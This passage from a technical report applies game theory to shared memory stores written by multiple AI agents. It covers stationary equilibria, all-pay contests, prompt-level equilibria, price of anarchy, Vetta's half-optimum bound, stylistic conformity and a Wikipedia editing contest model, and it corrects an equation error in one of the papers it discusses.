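A persistent store makes the game stochastic, and a strategy could then depend on the entire history. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, proved that there is an equilibrium in stationary mixed strategies, which depend only on the store's current state. The result assumes that the store has finitely many states, the agents have finitely many actions, and each agent discounts the future. In the proof, discounting gives each state a unique value to each agent for any fixed set of stationary strategies. A fixed-point theorem then yields strategies that are best responses to each other given those values.

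The bug-fix game shows what such a strategy looks like. Suppose that if neither agent writes the fix in this round, both can decide again in the next, with later payoffs multiplied by $\gamma$. Writing still brings 1 and having the other agent write still brings 3. Each agent writes with the same probability $p$ for as long as the entry is missing. An agent that is willing to randomise must expect 1 from either action, so

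$$1 = 3p + (1-p)\gamma, \qquad p = \frac{1-\gamma}{3-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this gives the earlier answer of 1/3. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it gives 1/21, and the entry takes nearly 11 rounds to appear on average, because more patient agents wait longer for each other to write it.

Fink's result extends to countably many states if payoffs are bounded, so it can still cover a store that grows without limit. It can fail when the range of states is continuous. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) describes an eight-player game by Levy and McLennan whose state is a number between 0 and 1 and which has no stationary equilibrium. A store that kept a continuous trust score could in principle have the same problem. Fink's result also depends on discounting. Without it, game theorists look for payoffs that agents can sustain over every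 sufficiently long horizon, and *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) lists as an open problem whether such equilibrium payoffs always exist with three or more players.

A more practical difficulty is that Fink's theorem assumes players know the state before they act, which an agent that retrieves five entries from a store of a million does not. If the number of rounds is fixed, Nash's theorem still applies, because there are only finitely many plans for what to write after each possible set of search results. But an agent's equilibrium strategy may then depend on everything it has retrieved so far, and it need not be simple.

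### When a small change decides everything

Last-write-wins and top-$k$ retrieval both make payoffs discontinuous. An entry saved a moment later than its rival gets the whole slot, and an entry that moves from place $k+1$ to place $k$ goes from no readers to many. The theorem of Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan requires continuous payoffs, so it cannot be used here to show that an equilibrium exists.

The single-slot registry left out the effort agents might spend on holding the slot. Suppose two agents compete for a slot worth 1. Each chooses an effort of at least 0, the larger effort wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Effort lowers an agent's payoff whether it wins or loses. It could mean rewriting the slot repeatedly or running many drafts through a copy of the ranking system.

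This contest has no pure equilibrium. If the agents' efforts differ, the winner could reduce its effort slightly and still win. If their efforts are equal and below 1, either agent could add a tiny amount and win the whole prize. If their efforts are equal and at least 1, each agent loses at least 1/2 on average and would do better with no effort.

It does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent draws its effort uniformly from $[0,1]$. Against such a rival, an effort of $x$ wins with probability $x$, so the expected payoff is

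$$x \cdot 1 - x = 0$$

for every $x$ between 0 and 1, and it is negative above 1. Every effort in the range is a best response, including a random one. Each agent spends 1/2 on average, so together they spend 1, the entire value of the slot. The winner's average effort is 2/3 and the loser's is 1/3. If the effort goes into a better entry, readers may get something for it. If it goes into overwriting, the prize is simply used up.

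Economists call this contest an all-pay auction and use it to study lobbying and research races. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) shows that with more than two players the auction has a continuum of equilibria, even when the players are identical. With three agents, two can play as before while the third makes no effort, since an effort of $x$ would beat both rivals only with probability $x^2$ and give it an expected payoff of $x^2 - x$, which is never positive. In another equilibrium, all three randomise. Total expected effort is 1 in both.

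A pure equilibrium can exist despite the jump. The padding contest had the same jump, and with a cap it had a pure equilibrium because extra length did not lower an agent's payoff. Here effort does lower it, and quasi-concavity fails. Against a rival whose effort is 0.5, an agent's payoff falls from 0 to nearly −0.5 as its effort rises, jumps to almost 0.5 once its effort passes the rival's, and then falls again. The agent does better with no effort, or with slightly more than the rival's, than with any amount in between.

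Later theorems establish when a game whose payoffs jump still has an equilibrium. In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved one that relies on the sum of the players' payoffs. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny 2020) explains that jumps often occur because one player takes something from another, in which case the total may still change smoothly. In the slot contest, the total is always 1 minus the two efforts. *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Reny 1999) gave a more general condition, better-reply security. A game meets it if two simpler conditions hold. First, whenever one player's payoff drops suddenly, another's rises. Second, each player has a strategy that secures almost its current payoff even if the others change theirs slightly. The slot contest meets both conditions, in mixed strategies as well, because an agent in a near-tie can always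 add a little effort or give up. It fails only the single-peak requirement, which Reny's theorem needs for a pure equilibrium but not for a mixed one.

*The Moroccan Public Procurement Game* (2025) describes an approach by Simon and Zame that leaves the tie-breaking rule open and solves for it together with the equilibrium. This would suit an operator who is free to choose how the store handles equal scores. An operator could also remove most of the jump in payoffs by dividing the space in proportion to effort, and a contest of that kind has a pure equilibrium.

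Real stores record effort in whole tokens or cents, so the contest is finite and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. The theorems about jumps are still useful because they show whether the continuous model, which is much easier to solve, also has one.

### Choosing a prompt instead of an action

Agents' owners choose prompts, and a model turns each prompt into writes. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* builds this step into the definition of equilibrium. Two players A and D choose prompts $x$ and $y$. Each player's model takes the prompt and the player's information and produces probabilities over actions. Let $U_A(x,y)$ and $U_D(x,y)$ be the expected payoffs that result. A reasoning equilibrium is a pair of prompts $(x^*, y^*)$ such that

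$$U_A(x^*, y^*) \ge U_A(x, y^*) \quad \text{and} \quad U_D(x^*, y^*) \ge U_D(x^*, y)$$

for every other available prompt $x$ or $y$. If both sets of prompts are finite, an equilibrium exists in which the players may choose their prompts at random. This is Nash's theorem again, with prompts in the place of actions.

An equilibrium over prompts may not be an equilibrium over actions, because there may be no available prompt that produces the best action. The paper's example is rock-paper-scissors with two prompts per player. A prompt to exploit the opponent's habits makes A's model play paper 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each. A similar prompt makes D's model play paper 40% of the time and the others 30% each. Each player's other prompt makes the model play all three moves equally often. The paper reports small gains for A from some pairs of prompts, but with these probabilities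 every pair gives both players an average payoff of exactly 0, so the two exploiting prompts are an equilibrium over prompts. They are not an equilibrium over actions, because D could gain an average of 0.4 per game by always playing scissors, which neither of its prompts makes the model do.

In a registry, this kind of restriction could help the firms. Suppose each of the five firms can choose a neutral prompt, under which its agent slants 10% of the time, or a promotional prompt, under which it slants 60% of the time because the model often refuses. Slanting more still raises a firm's own payoff, so every firm picks the promotional prompt. Each firm's expected payoff is then −4.2, compared with −7 if the agents slanted every time. A player facing fixed opponents never does worse with a free choice of actions than with a limited set of prompts, but here all five firms do better because all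 of them are restricted.

The theorem assumes that the information each model sees is fixed. When a shared store persists, part of that information is what other agents wrote earlier, so the same prompt can lead to different writes as the store changes.

### More than one equilibrium

None of these theorems determines which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two agents contribute to a store and can check their entries before saving them. Checking lowers an agent's payoff by 2. If both check, the store is reliable and worth 6 to each. If either fails to check, both agents have to verify whatever they read, and the store is worth only 1 to each.

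| | B checks | B doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 4, 4 | −1, 1 |
| **A doesn't check** | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to check, since an agent that stopped would reduce its own payoff from 4 to 1. It is also an equilibrium for neither to check, since an agent that started alone would reduce its payoff from 1 to −1. Welfare is 8 when both check and 2 when neither does, with the same agents, merge rule and payoff function. This failure differs from the one in the slanting game, which had no good equilibrium.

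How firmly the agents are stuck in an equilibrium depends on how much they lose by trying something else. One of Nash's examples has two players who each get 1 if both choose a particular action and 0 otherwise. In a shared store, the equivalent would be a new tagging scheme that takes no extra work to use but helps only if both agents adopt it. It is an equilibrium for neither agent to adopt the scheme, but Nash calls this type of equilibrium unstable, because even a slight chance that the other agent will adopt makes adopting worthwhile. In the checking game, by contrast, checking is worthwhile only if the other agent checks with a probability above 0.4.

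In larger groups, each agent needs far more confidence that each of the others will check. If five agents share the store and a single unchecked entry makes it unreliable, each must believe that the probability of all four others checking is above 0.4. If they act independently, each of them must check about 80% of the time. Agents that run on the same model may not act independently, which *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* leaves to future work. Two identical copies would tend to make the same choice, which helps in the checking game but hurts in the bug-fix game, where exactly one of them should write. An operator could publish each agent's checking record to build the confidence needed for the good equilibrium, but poor records would push the agents towards the bad one.

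## How much welfare equilibrium play loses

The checking game has one equilibrium with welfare 8 and another with welfare 2, so an operator can know that a store will settle into equilibrium without knowing how good the outcome will be. The welfare lost in equilibrium depends on the write externality, which is the effect of one agent's write on everyone else's payoffs. The sign of this effect determines whether agents write too much or too little. For some stores, a theorem guarantees that every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible value. That guarantee can be lost if agents delete entries, if the store becomes cluttered, or if writing goes unrewarded.

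### The write externality

Suppose each agent $i$ chooses how much to write, a number $x_i$, and payoffs change smoothly with everyone's choices. A small increase in $x_i$ changes welfare $W$ by

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\partial u_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The sum over the other agents is the write externality, $E_i$. At an interior equilibrium, where no agent writes the minimum or maximum amount allowed, each agent's own marginal payoff $\partial u_i/\partial x_i$ is zero, because otherwise it would gain by writing slightly more or less. This leaves $\partial W/\partial x_i = E_i$, so a little more writing by agent $i$ would raise welfare if $E_i$ is positive, and a little less would if $E_i$ is negative. At an interior welfare optimum, the whole right-hand side is zero.

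For example, let five agents have the payoffs

$$u_i = 4x_i - \frac{x_i^2}{2} + e\sum_{j \ne i} x_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the number of entries agent $i$ writes and $e$ is the effect of one entry on each other agent. An agent's own marginal payoff is $4 - x_i$, so every agent writes 4 entries whatever the value of $e$. The optimum is $4 + 4e$.

| Effect on each other agent | Entries per agent at equilibrium | Entries per agent at optimum | Welfare at equilibrium | Welfare at optimum |
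|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (useful entries) | 4 | 6 | 80 | 90 |
| −0.5 (clutter) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The loss per agent is $(4e)^2/2$, so halving the externality cuts the loss to a quarter. An operator can therefore tolerate small externalities and concentrate on large ones. In the clutter case, a charge of 2 per entry would bring each agent down to the optimum, but the operator would have to know the externality to set the charge.

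*Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (Dubey, 1983) showed that equilibria of games with smooth payoffs are generally Pareto inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one player better off and none worse off. The clutter case shows why. If all five agents cut back from 4 entries to 3.9, each gains 0.2 because the others write less, and loses only 0.005 from writing less itself, because its own marginal payoff is zero at 4 entries.

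The derivative describes only small changes, so if welfare has several peaks, the best outcome may lie in the opposite direction from the one the derivative indicates. When a write is a yes-or-no choice, as in the slanting game, the same comparison works with differences instead of derivatives.

### Price of anarchy and price of stability

The price of anarchy is the welfare of the best possible outcome divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the idea in 1999 as the "coordination ratio", and Papadimitriou gave it its present name in 2001. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), the journal version of their 1999 paper, is about agents that send traffic over parallel network links. It measures cost rather than welfare, so its ratio is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost.

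When two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links, it is an equilibrium for both to choose by coin toss. Half the time they choose the same link, which then carries 2 units, so the busier link carries 1.5 units on average, compared with 1 if they used separate links. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that with two identical links, the ratio of average equilibrium load to optimal load on the busier link never exceeds 3/2, however many agents there are.

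The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, argue that this is the right measure when someone can propose a plan that each participant then accepts or rejects. In one of their examples, $k$ users each choose between a link that costs 1 and a link that costs $k$, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If all of them use the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who switched alone would also pay 1, so this is an equilibrium, and its total cost is $k$ times the minimum. Sharing the cheap link is an equilibrium too, so the price of anarchy is $k$ and the price of stability is 1.

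In the checking game, the price of anarchy is 4 and the price of stability is 1. The price of stability is the relevant figure for an operator that can announce "everyone checks" and be believed. If nobody can coordinate the agents, the price of anarchy is the safer figure to use.

Even the best equilibrium can be poor. Anshelevich and colleagues describe users who can share a route costing slightly more than 1 in total, while user $i$ also has a private route costing $1/i$. With ten users, an equal share is slightly more than 1/10, so user 10 leaves for its private route. The remaining nine then pay slightly more than 1/9 each, so user 9 leaves, and so on. In the only equilibrium, everyone uses a private route and the total cost is about 2.93. A shared store that splits its running costs equally could lose agents in the same way if some of them had cheap private alternatives.

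Both ratios are misleading when welfare can be zero or negative. In the table above, the agents lose 10 in each case, but the ratio is 1.125 for useful entries and undefined for clutter. In the slanting game, the optimum is 0 and the equilibrium is −35, so the ratio is 0, which looks better than the perfect score of 1. If an accurate registry is worth 12 to each of the five agents, the ratio becomes 60/25, or 2.4, although the incentives and the loss of 35 are unchanged. A ratio is informative only if zero welfare has a definite meaning, such as having no store, and even then it is worth also stating the difference between optimal and equilibrium welfare.

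Papers also differ in whether they put the optimum in the numerator or the denominator of the ratio. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) puts it in the denominator, so its price of anarchy lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. A value of 1/2 in that paper is equivalent to 2 in this report.

### When every equilibrium achieves half the optimum

In 2002 Adrian Vetta proved a bound that applies to many games in which agents add things to a common set. Suppose each agent $i$ contributes a set of entries $s_i$ and the store holds all of them. Let $V(s)$ be the store's total value to everyone, including any outside readers, and let $V(s_{-i})$ be its value without agent $i$'s entries. The theorem needs four conditions:

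- **No harm from additions.** $V$ is never negative, and adding an entry never lowers it.
- **Diminishing returns.** An entry adds at least as much to a small store as to a larger one that contains it. Mathematicians call such a function submodular.
- **Credit.** Each agent's payoff is at least its marginal contribution: $u_i(s) \ge V(s) - V(s_{-i})$.
- **Budget.** The agents' payoffs sum to no more than $V(s)$.

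A game that meets the diminishing-returns, credit and budget conditions is called a valid utility game. If additions also never reduce the total value, every Nash equilibrium has at least half the optimal value.

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives a short version of the proof. Let $s$ be an equilibrium and $s^*$ the optimum. Imagine that agent $i$ alone switches to the entries it would write at the optimum. It can't gain by this, because $s$ is an equilibrium. Adding up over all the agents and applying the budget condition gives

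$$V(s) \ge \sum_i u_i(s) \ge \sum_i u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}).$$

By the credit condition, each term on the right is at least what agent $i$'s optimal entries would add to the other agents' equilibrium entries. By diminishing returns, those entries would add no more than that to a larger store. So replace the other agents' entries with a store that holds the whole of $s$ plus the optimal entries of agents 1 to $i-1$. The sum now describes adding the optimal entries to the equilibrium store, one agent at a time. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

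$$\sum_i u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \ge V(s \cup s^*) - V(s) \ge V(s^*) - V(s).$$

The last step holds because adding entries never lowers $V$. Combining the two lines gives $V(s) \ge V(s^*) - V(s)$, so $V(s)$ is at least half of $V(s^*)$. If a store lacked more than half of the achievable value, some agent could gain by supplying part of what was missing, so the store would not be an equilibrium.

The guarantee improves when entries overlap less. *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (2016) reviews a refined bound, under which equilibria achieve at least $1/(1+c)$ of the optimum. The curvature $c$ is 0 if each contribution is worth the same whatever else is in the store, and 1 if other contributions can make a contribution worthless.

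Some valid utility games have no pure equilibrium, but the bound doesn't depend on one. Roughgarden shows that any bound proved this way also covers mixed equilibria. It also covers the average outcome among agents that keep learning, provided each does about as well over time as its best single action would have done. This is useful for language-model agents, which may never settle on fixed strategies.

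### A coverage example

Ten agents each write one entry. Topic A is worth 10, and its writers share that value equally. There are at least nine other topics, worth 1 each. A topic's value counts once toward total welfare, however many agents write on it.

If all ten agents write on A, each gets 1 and the store is worth 10. An agent that moved to another topic would also get 1, so no agent gains by moving. If one agent wrote on A and the others covered nine different topics, the store would be worth 19. With $n$ agents and topic A worth $n$, the equilibrium is worth $n$ and the optimum $2n-1$, so the price of anarchy approaches 2 as $n$ grows. This example meets all four of Vetta's conditions, so his bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

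The best equilibrium, with nine agents on A and one elsewhere, is hardly better. It is worth 11, so the price of stability is 19/11, or about 1.73. The result doesn't depend on the tie between A and the other topics. If A were worth 10.1, writing on it would be a dominant strategy and all ten agents would do so.

Agents may fail to spread out across topics even if they care only about the group's total payoff. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves that the worst-case ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare in valid utility games stays at 2 however altruistic the players are. Its example has two agents and two topics, X and Y, worth 1 each. One agent must write on X or Y, and its partner can write on X or write nothing. If the first agent picks X and its partner writes nothing, the store is worth 1, although it would be worth 2 if the first agent moved to Y and its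 partner took X. Neither move raises the total on its own, so even a perfectly altruistic agent has no reason to make it unless the two coordinate.

Vetta's bound also assumes that agents respond to what all the others are doing. An agent that retrieves five entries from a large store may not know which topics the others have covered. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) studies agents that can't observe some of the others' choices. When a topic's value counts only once, as here, the best achievable guarantee falls below half of the optimal welfare if even one agent can't observe another. When extra writers on a topic add nearly as much as the first, the guarantee stays above half even if no agent can observe any other.

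Nobody seems to have applied the theorem to an agent memory. In a fairly close case, *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) proves that a game between competing generative-AI tools is a valid utility game with a price of anarchy of 2.

### Stores that break the premises

Clutter is probably the most common way for a real store to fall outside the theorem. Suppose a store has ten good entries on a topic, each worth 10 to outside readers, and a search returns ten results. Each of ten agents can add a promotional entry that outranks one of the good ones. It brings its author 1 and is worth nothing to readers. With $m$ promotional entries, the total value is

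$$V = 100 - 9m.$$

Each agent always gains by adding a promotional entry, so all ten add one, and the store's value falls from 100 to 10, a price of anarchy of 10. The conditions on diminishing returns, credit and budget all hold, and only the condition that additions do no harm fails. The proof fails at its last step, because adding the equilibrium entries to the optimal store destroys most of its value. If a promotional entry brought its author only 0.1, the agents would still write it, the store would be worth 1, and the price of anarchy would be 100. So no fixed bound on the price of anarchy holds for stores of this kind.

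Deletion causes the same failure. The theorem treats a strategy as a set of things to add. We could count "delete entry 7" as one of those things, but adding it would lower the value whenever entry 7 was useful. Overwriting is worse because the final text depends on who saved last, so the value isn't a function of the set of writes.

Contradictory entries can violate two conditions at once. Say a correct entry is worth 10 to readers on its own, but only 5 next to an entry that contradicts it, because readers have to guess which is right. Adding the contradictory entry then lowers the store's value. If an agent also adds a second source that supports the correct entry, it might raise the value from 5 to 8, whereas it would have added nothing without the contradiction. The second source is therefore worth more in the larger store, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

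Entries that are useful only in combination also have increasing returns. If two agents each hold half of a set of instructions, and the halves are worth 10 together and nothing apart, it is an equilibrium for neither to write. The store is then worth 0, which is less than half of the 10 it could be worth.

The credit condition excludes many public goods. In the bug-fix game with a writing cost of 4, an entry adds 2 to total welfare but leaves its author with −1, so the theorem doesn't apply.

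The conditions can be restated in terms of the externality. Suppose $V$ is the sum of everyone's payoffs and an agent that writes nothing gets nothing. Let $E_i$ now be the total effect of agent $i$'s entries on everyone else. Its marginal contribution is $u_i + E_i$. The credit condition requires this to be at most $u_i$, and the condition that additions do no harm requires it to be at least 0, so

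$$-u_i \le E_i \le 0.$$

Under these assumptions, the theorem covers stores where writers take value from each other but never destroy more than they gain. It does not cover stores that depend on help that writers get no reward for, or stores where a writer can do great damage for a small private gain.

### Writers who conform too much

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, solve a game in which the welfare loss can be calculated exactly. The shared object is language use rather than an agent memory. Writers use the same language model, and each decides how far to adopt its style.

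A style is a list of probabilities over linguistic features, such as word choices and sentence constructions. The model's style is $q$ and author $i$'s preferred style is $r_i$. The author picks a level of conformity $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 and ends up with the style $a_i = (1-\lambda_i)r_i + \lambda_i q$. Its payoff is

$$U_i = -\frac{b_i}{2}\lVert a_i - q\rVert^2 - \frac{c_i}{2}\lVert a_i - r_i\rVert^2 + \frac{\theta_i}{2(n-1)}\sum_{j\ne i}\lVert a_i - a_j\rVert^2.$$

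The term with $b_i$ rewards writing like the model, which makes text clear and easy to read. The term with $c_i$ penalises giving up one's own style, and the term with $\theta_i$ rewards being different from other authors.

Thejaswi and colleagues assume that the authors' preferred styles differ from the model's in unrelated directions (in mathematical terms, the differences are orthogonal). Each author's best level of conformity then doesn't depend on what the others do, so everyone has a dominant strategy and there is a single equilibrium. If all authors have the same $b$, $c$ and $\theta$, the equilibrium and the optimum are

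$$\lambda^{\text{eq}} = \frac{b-\theta}{b-\theta+c}, \qquad \lambda^{\text{opt}} = \frac{b-2\theta}{b-2\theta+c},$$

with 0 in place of any negative value. The optimum counts $\theta$ twice because a difference between two authors benefits both of them, while each author counts only its own benefit. So if authors value being distinct, every author who conforms at all conforms too much. An author who refuses to conform still loses when others do, because there is less variety to stand out from.

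When $b > 2\theta$, the welfare loss per author is

$$\frac{(c\,d\,\theta)^2}{2K(K+\theta)^2},$$

where $K = b+c-2\theta$ and $d$ is the distance between an author's preferred style and the model's. Two numerical cases, with $d = 1$, show how much the result depends on the parameters. The "price of monoculture" in the table is the diversity of styles at the optimum divided by the diversity at equilibrium.

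| | $b=4,\ c=1,\ \theta=1$ | $b=3,\ c=1,\ \theta=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity at equilibrium | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Conformity at optimum | 0.67 | 0 |
| Price of monoculture | 1.78 | 4 |
| Welfare per author at equilibrium | −0.344 | 0 |
| Welfare per author at optimum | −0.333 | 0.5 |

With $\theta = 1$, the optimum has 78% more diversity than the equilibrium, but each author loses only about 0.01. A high price of monoculture therefore doesn't imply a large welfare loss. With $\theta = 2$, nobody should conform, and conforming halfway uses up the entire benefit. A price of anarchy would be meaningless in both cases, since equilibrium welfare is negative in one and zero in the other. The price of monoculture is finite for any given parameters, but it can grow without bound as $\theta$ becomes large relative to $c$.

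These figures count only the authors' welfare. If readers also value variety, the loss is larger, because no author considers the readers' benefit. But the externality can change sign when styles are related. Suppose two authors prefer the same style and one already writes more like the model. If that author conforms further, the two become easier to tell apart, and the other benefits.

Thejaswi and colleagues ran only synthetic simulations, with parameters that they did not estimate from real writers, so their simulations show that excessive conformity can happen but not how common it is. The nearest parallel in a shared store would be agents that all phrase their entries in the way a search system favours. In their game, however, writers can't change the AI model's style, whereas agents in a shared store change what they read. A version in which the AI model retrains on the writers' text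 would be closer to a shared store. Conforming would then also shift the common style towards the writers who hold out, and Thejaswi and colleagues leave open whether that would reduce or increase the excess conformity.

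## Competing for space in one document

Agents that edit the same page compete for space, because each sentence one agent adds leaves the others with a smaller share of what readers see. The most developed equilibrium model of this competition seems to be one of Wikipedia editing by Santhanakrishnan Anand, Ofer Arazy, Narayan Mandayam and Oded Nov, who published versions of it in 2013, 2021 and 2023. The game has a single equilibrium, in which the contributors who can edit with the least effort own most of the article, and the group's effort to compete for ownership offsets much of the article's value. The model predicts who will own a page, but it can't predict the page's quality because it has no term for whether a sentence is true.

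### The editing game

Anand, Arazy and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Competitive Editing in Wikipedia*, assume that each contributor wants to own as much of an article as possible, meaning that its text survives later edits. The motive may be commercial, as when a public relations firm edits a client's article, or just a sincere wish to see one's own view represented. If contributor $i$ has an amount $x_i$ of content in the article and the total is $X$, its payoff is

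$$u_i = \frac{x_i}{X} - (L\beta_i + t)\,x_i - f_i.$$

The first term is the contributor's share of the article. In the second term, $\beta_i$ is the usual size of the contributor's edits, the constant $L$ converts size into effort, and $t$ is the extra effort of complying with Wikipedia's neutrality rules. The fixed effort $f_i$ covers work such as sitting on committees. It doesn't depend on $x_i$, so it doesn't affect how much the contributor writes.

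Economists call this a Tullock contest or a lottery contest. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) traces it to Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, or spending resources to capture wealth instead of creating it. Economists also use it to model advertising and research races.

### Solving for the equilibrium

Write $a_i = L\beta_i + t$ for contributor $i$'s cost per unit of content, and $A$ for the sum of these costs over all $N$ contributors. One more unit of content raises contributor $i$'s share by $(X - x_i)/X^2$. The contributor keeps writing until this gain equals the cost:

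$$\frac{X - x_i}{X^2} = a_i.$$

Adding up these equations for all $N$ contributors gives $(N-1)/X = A$, so the total content is

$$X = \frac{N-1}{A}.$$

Putting this back into the first equation gives contributor $i$'s share:

$$\frac{x_i}{X} = 1 - a_iX = 1 - \frac{(N-1)\,a_i}{A}.$$

Ghosh and Goldberg (2023) note in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* that a contest of this kind has no other equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

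If three contributors have costs of 1, 1 and 1.5, then $A = 3.5$ and $X = 4/7$. The first two each own 3/7 of the article. The third, whose costs are only 50% higher, owns 1/7, a third of what each of the others owns.

Multiplying the share by the total gives the amount each contributor writes:

$$x_i = \frac{(N-1)\,[A - (N-1)a_i]}{A^2}.$$

The formula for $x_i$ in the 2021 paper is missing a factor of $N-1$. It gives a total content of $1/A$, but the paper's appendix implies $(N-1)/A$. The error makes no difference with two contributors, but with 100 it understates everyone's content by a factor of 99. The error doesn't affect the shares, which Anand and colleagues compare with the Wikipedia data.

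### Contributors who drop out

The share formula gives a negative number for a contributor whose cost is too high. Anand and colleagues replace negative shares with zero but leave those contributors' costs in $A$, so the remaining shares add up to more than 100%. With costs of 1, 1 and 3, for example, their method gives the first two contributors 60% each. The correct shares are 50% each, because the first two contributors are playing a two-person game once the third drops out.

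Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, give the correct rule. In the notation used here, it starts with the two cheapest contributors, who always take part, and considers the others in order of cost. If $p$ contributors are already in and their costs sum to $A_p$, the next one joins only if its cost is below

$$\frac{A_p}{p-1}.$$

This threshold is the value a newcomer would get from a first unit of content. The share formula then applies to the contributors who joined.

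The correction changes one of the 2021 paper's main conclusions, that in a large group everyone with below-average costs keeps some of the article. Suppose ten contributors have costs of 1, 2, ..., 10. The uncorrected method leaves six owners, whose shares add up to 256%. In the actual equilibrium, only the two contributors with the lowest costs write any of the article, and they own 2/3 and 1/3 of it. Competition for a page can therefore exclude far more contributors than the paper suggests.

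### How much effort the contest uses up

A contributor's payoff in equilibrium, leaving out the fixed cost, is the square of its share. If $c_i$ is the share, contributor $i$ spends $a_i x_i = c_i(1 - c_i)$ and keeps $c_i^2$. The shares sum to 1, so the group's total spending is

$$1 - (c_1^2 + \dots + c_N^2).$$

In the example with costs of 1, 1 and 1.5, the contributors together spend 30/49 of the prize, or about 61%. When all $N$ contributors have the same cost, each owns $1/N$ of the document and together they spend $(N-1)/N$ of the prize, which is 50% for two contributors, 80% for five and 99% for 100. By comparison, two agents competing for a single winner-take-all slot spend all of its value.

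The fraction spent doesn't depend on the common cost. If the cost of writing falls to a tenth for everyone, each contributor writes ten times as much and spends the same as before. The fraction doesn't depend on the value of the prize either, as *Success functions in large contests* (2024) points out for contests with linear costs.

In other versions of the contest, the players' effort uses up more of the prize's value. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) considers rules under which shares depend on effort raised to a power, and finds that the players' total effort equals the full value of the prize if the power is 2 or higher. Anand and colleagues assume that everyone writes at once, but real edits come one after another. *Optimal Sequential Contests* shows that when players move in sequence, the total effort of even a few players can nearly equal the value of the prize.

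If all contributors cut back by the same proportion, they would keep the same shares at a lower cost. By cutting back far enough, they could bring their combined payoff as close to 1 as they liked. In equilibrium, the combined payoff of identical contributors is only $1/N$, so the price of anarchy is $N$ if we count only the contributors' payoffs.

Counting outside readers can reverse this verdict, because an article that nobody works on is useless to them. At equilibrium, one more unit of content from contributor $i$ reduces the other contributors' shares by $a_i$ in total. If that unit is worth $r$ to readers, the write externality is $r - a_i$. The contest produces too much text when $r$ is below $a_i$ and too little when it is above. Thach and colleagues study platforms that run design and programming competitions, and treat total effort as something to maximise because even losing entries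 can be useful. On a page of fixed length, effort is more likely to be wasted, since much of it may go into replacing one acceptable sentence with another.

### Neutrality rules as a first move

The second level of the model is a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The Wikipedia community moves first and chooses $t$, the burden of its neutrality rules. Contributors see $t$ and then play the editing game. The community wants ownership to be spread evenly, on the theory that an article with many owners is less likely to favour one point of view. It measures evenness by entropy,

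$$H = -\sum_i c_i \ln c_i,$$

which is highest when everyone owns the same share.

Raising $t$ adds the same amount to everyone's cost, so the proportional differences in cost shrink and the contributors' shares move closer together. Total content also falls, because every sentence takes more effort. The table shows the effect on the three contributors whose costs at $t = 0$ are 1, 1 and 1.5. It gives entropy as a fraction of the maximum for three contributors.

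| Rule burden $t$ | Shares | Entropy | Total content | Part of the prize spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43%, 43%, 14% | 0.91 | 0.57 | 61% |
| 1 | 38%, 38%, 23% | 0.98 | 0.31 | 65% |
| 10 | 34%, 34%, 31% | 1.00 | 0.06 | 67% |

Entropy keeps rising with $t$, so a community that cared only about evenness would raise the burden without limit, and shares would become equal as the page emptied. Anand and colleagues avoid this by capping $t$, but the cap comes from outside the model. If the community also valued content, its objective would itself limit $t$.

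The rules also don't reduce the effort contributors put into competing. More equal shares make the competition closer, so total effort rises slightly, and more and more of it goes into compliance. At $t = 10$, compliance accounts for about 90% of all effort. A fee of the same size would have the same effect on the shares and the amount of text, but the operator would collect the money and could spend it on something useful.

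In the paper, "creators", who usually make large edits, lose ownership to "curators", who make small ones. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the neutrality rules, but in their model creators lose because their costs are higher, and the rules reduce that disadvantage. In the table, the share of the article owned by the contributor with the highest cost rises from 14% to 31% as the burden of the rules increases. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Collaboration in Wikipedia* (Anand, Arazy and colleagues, 2013), the group's first version, had no neutrality rules and already predicted that contributors with higher costs would own less.

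### The test on Wikipedia

For the 2021 paper, Anand and colleagues took 1,000 articles, spread evenly over 25 topics and four ranges of revision count, from the January 2012 version of the English Wikipedia. They removed the articles with only one contributor, which left 864 articles and 219,811 contributors, about half of them unregistered.

An algorithm assigned each sentence to the person who first added it. That person lost the sentence when others deleted or rewrote more than half of it, and someone who made a major revision could take it over. Each person's edit size was the average number of single-character changes across all their edits in the sample. The researchers put these averages into the share formula and compared the predicted shares with the measured ones.

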